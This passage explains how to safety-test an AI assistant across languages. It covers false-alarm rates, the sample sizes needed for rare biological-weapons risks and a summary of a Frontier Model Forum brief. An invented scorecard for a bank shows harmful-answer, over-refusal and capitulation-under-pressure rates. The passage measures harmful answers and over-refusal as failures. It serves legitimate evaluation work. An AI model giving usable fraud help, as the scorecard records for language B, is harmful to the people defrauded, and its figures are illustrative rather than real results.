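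Testing many languages also produces false alarms. If ten languages are all as safe as the baseline and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5% threshold is 40%. A stricter threshold of 0.5% per comparison lowers that chance to about 5%, but requires about 990 prompts per language instead of about 590.

### Testing for severe risks

These sample sizes are large enough for common harms such as fraud, but too small for help with biological weapons, where one harmful answer in a thousand could be too many. Ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 prompts in each language with no harmful answers, and very few people have both the scientific knowledge and the fluency to write those prompts in Telugu.

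In its July 2026 brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber risks, the Frontier Model Forum proposes measuring instead how much further a user can get with the model than without it. This comparison needs a baseline in the same language, such as the results of a Telugu web search for a test in Telugu. The result also depends on the country, because information that adds little risk where laws control access to biological materials may give real help where they don't.

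The brief suggests three tiers of coverage: full testing in priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. It recommends wider coverage for deliberate misuse, since an attacker can choose any language, however few customers speak it. Developers could start with a small screening test in many languages and run the full test in any language where the model fails. The brief also advises keeping the test prompts private. Outside translators and translation services can leak them, and a model may already have seen the English originals of a translated public test.

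These recommendations are sensible, but the brief comes from the developers' own industry body and sets no sample sizes or pass marks. A developer could follow most of it and still publish little that outsiders could check.

### A scorecard for three languages

The scorecard below is invented. The bank gave the model 600 harmful and 600 harmless prompts in each language, running each prompt five times. A harmful prompt counts as answered harmfully if the judge flagged any of the five answers. Otherwise, it gets the most common label among the five. The bank set three passing requirements in advance: the model must do at least 85% of the matched tasks correctly, the upper end of the interval for harmful answers must be below 4%, and over-refusal must be below 5%.

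| | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched harmless tasks done correctly | 94% | 93% | 38% |
| Harmful prompts refused or answered safely | 576 | 516 | 150 |
| Harmful prompts answered harmfully | 9 | 72 | 12 |
| Harmful prompts not understood | 15 | 12 | 438 |
| Unsafe-response rate (95% interval) | 1.5% (0.8–2.8) | 12.0% (9.6–14.8) | 2.0% (1.1–3.5) |
| Over-refusal rate | 3% | 4% | 2% |
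| Harmful answers the judge caught in its check | 92% | 90% | 55% |
| Hierarchy compliance rate | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Correct answers dropped under pressure, beyond normal variation | 4% | 7% | Too few to score |
| Decision | Deploy | Restrict or retrain | Withhold judgement |

In language A, the model is competent and safe enough to deploy. The bank should keep a sample of the prompts unpublished and rerun the test whenever the developer updates the model.

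The model is just as competent in language B, so customers who want help with fraud would get fluent, usable answers. The bank could restrict the assistant to a few subjects, such as opening hours and card replacement, and add a filter that it has tested in language B. Or it could ask the developer for more safety training and then test the new version on fresh prompts, because the old ones may be in the training data.

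In language C, the model meets both safety limits and would pass a test that had no competence score. But it didn't understand 438 of the 600 harmful prompts. Of the 162 it understood, it answered 12 harmfully, or 7.4%. The judge caught only 55% of harmful answers when it was checked, so the real number is probably closer to 22, or about 13% of the prompts the model understood. That is about as bad as in language B. The estimate is too uncertain to call the model unsafe in language C, but there is also no good evidence that it is safe.

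The bank shouldn't launch the assistant in language C, where it would also fail most customers who ask ordinary questions. For now, human staff can serve these customers while the bank finds a better judge. When the developer releases a version that understands the language, the bank should repeat the safety test along with the competence test, because the low rate of unsafe responses may rise as the model's understanding improves.
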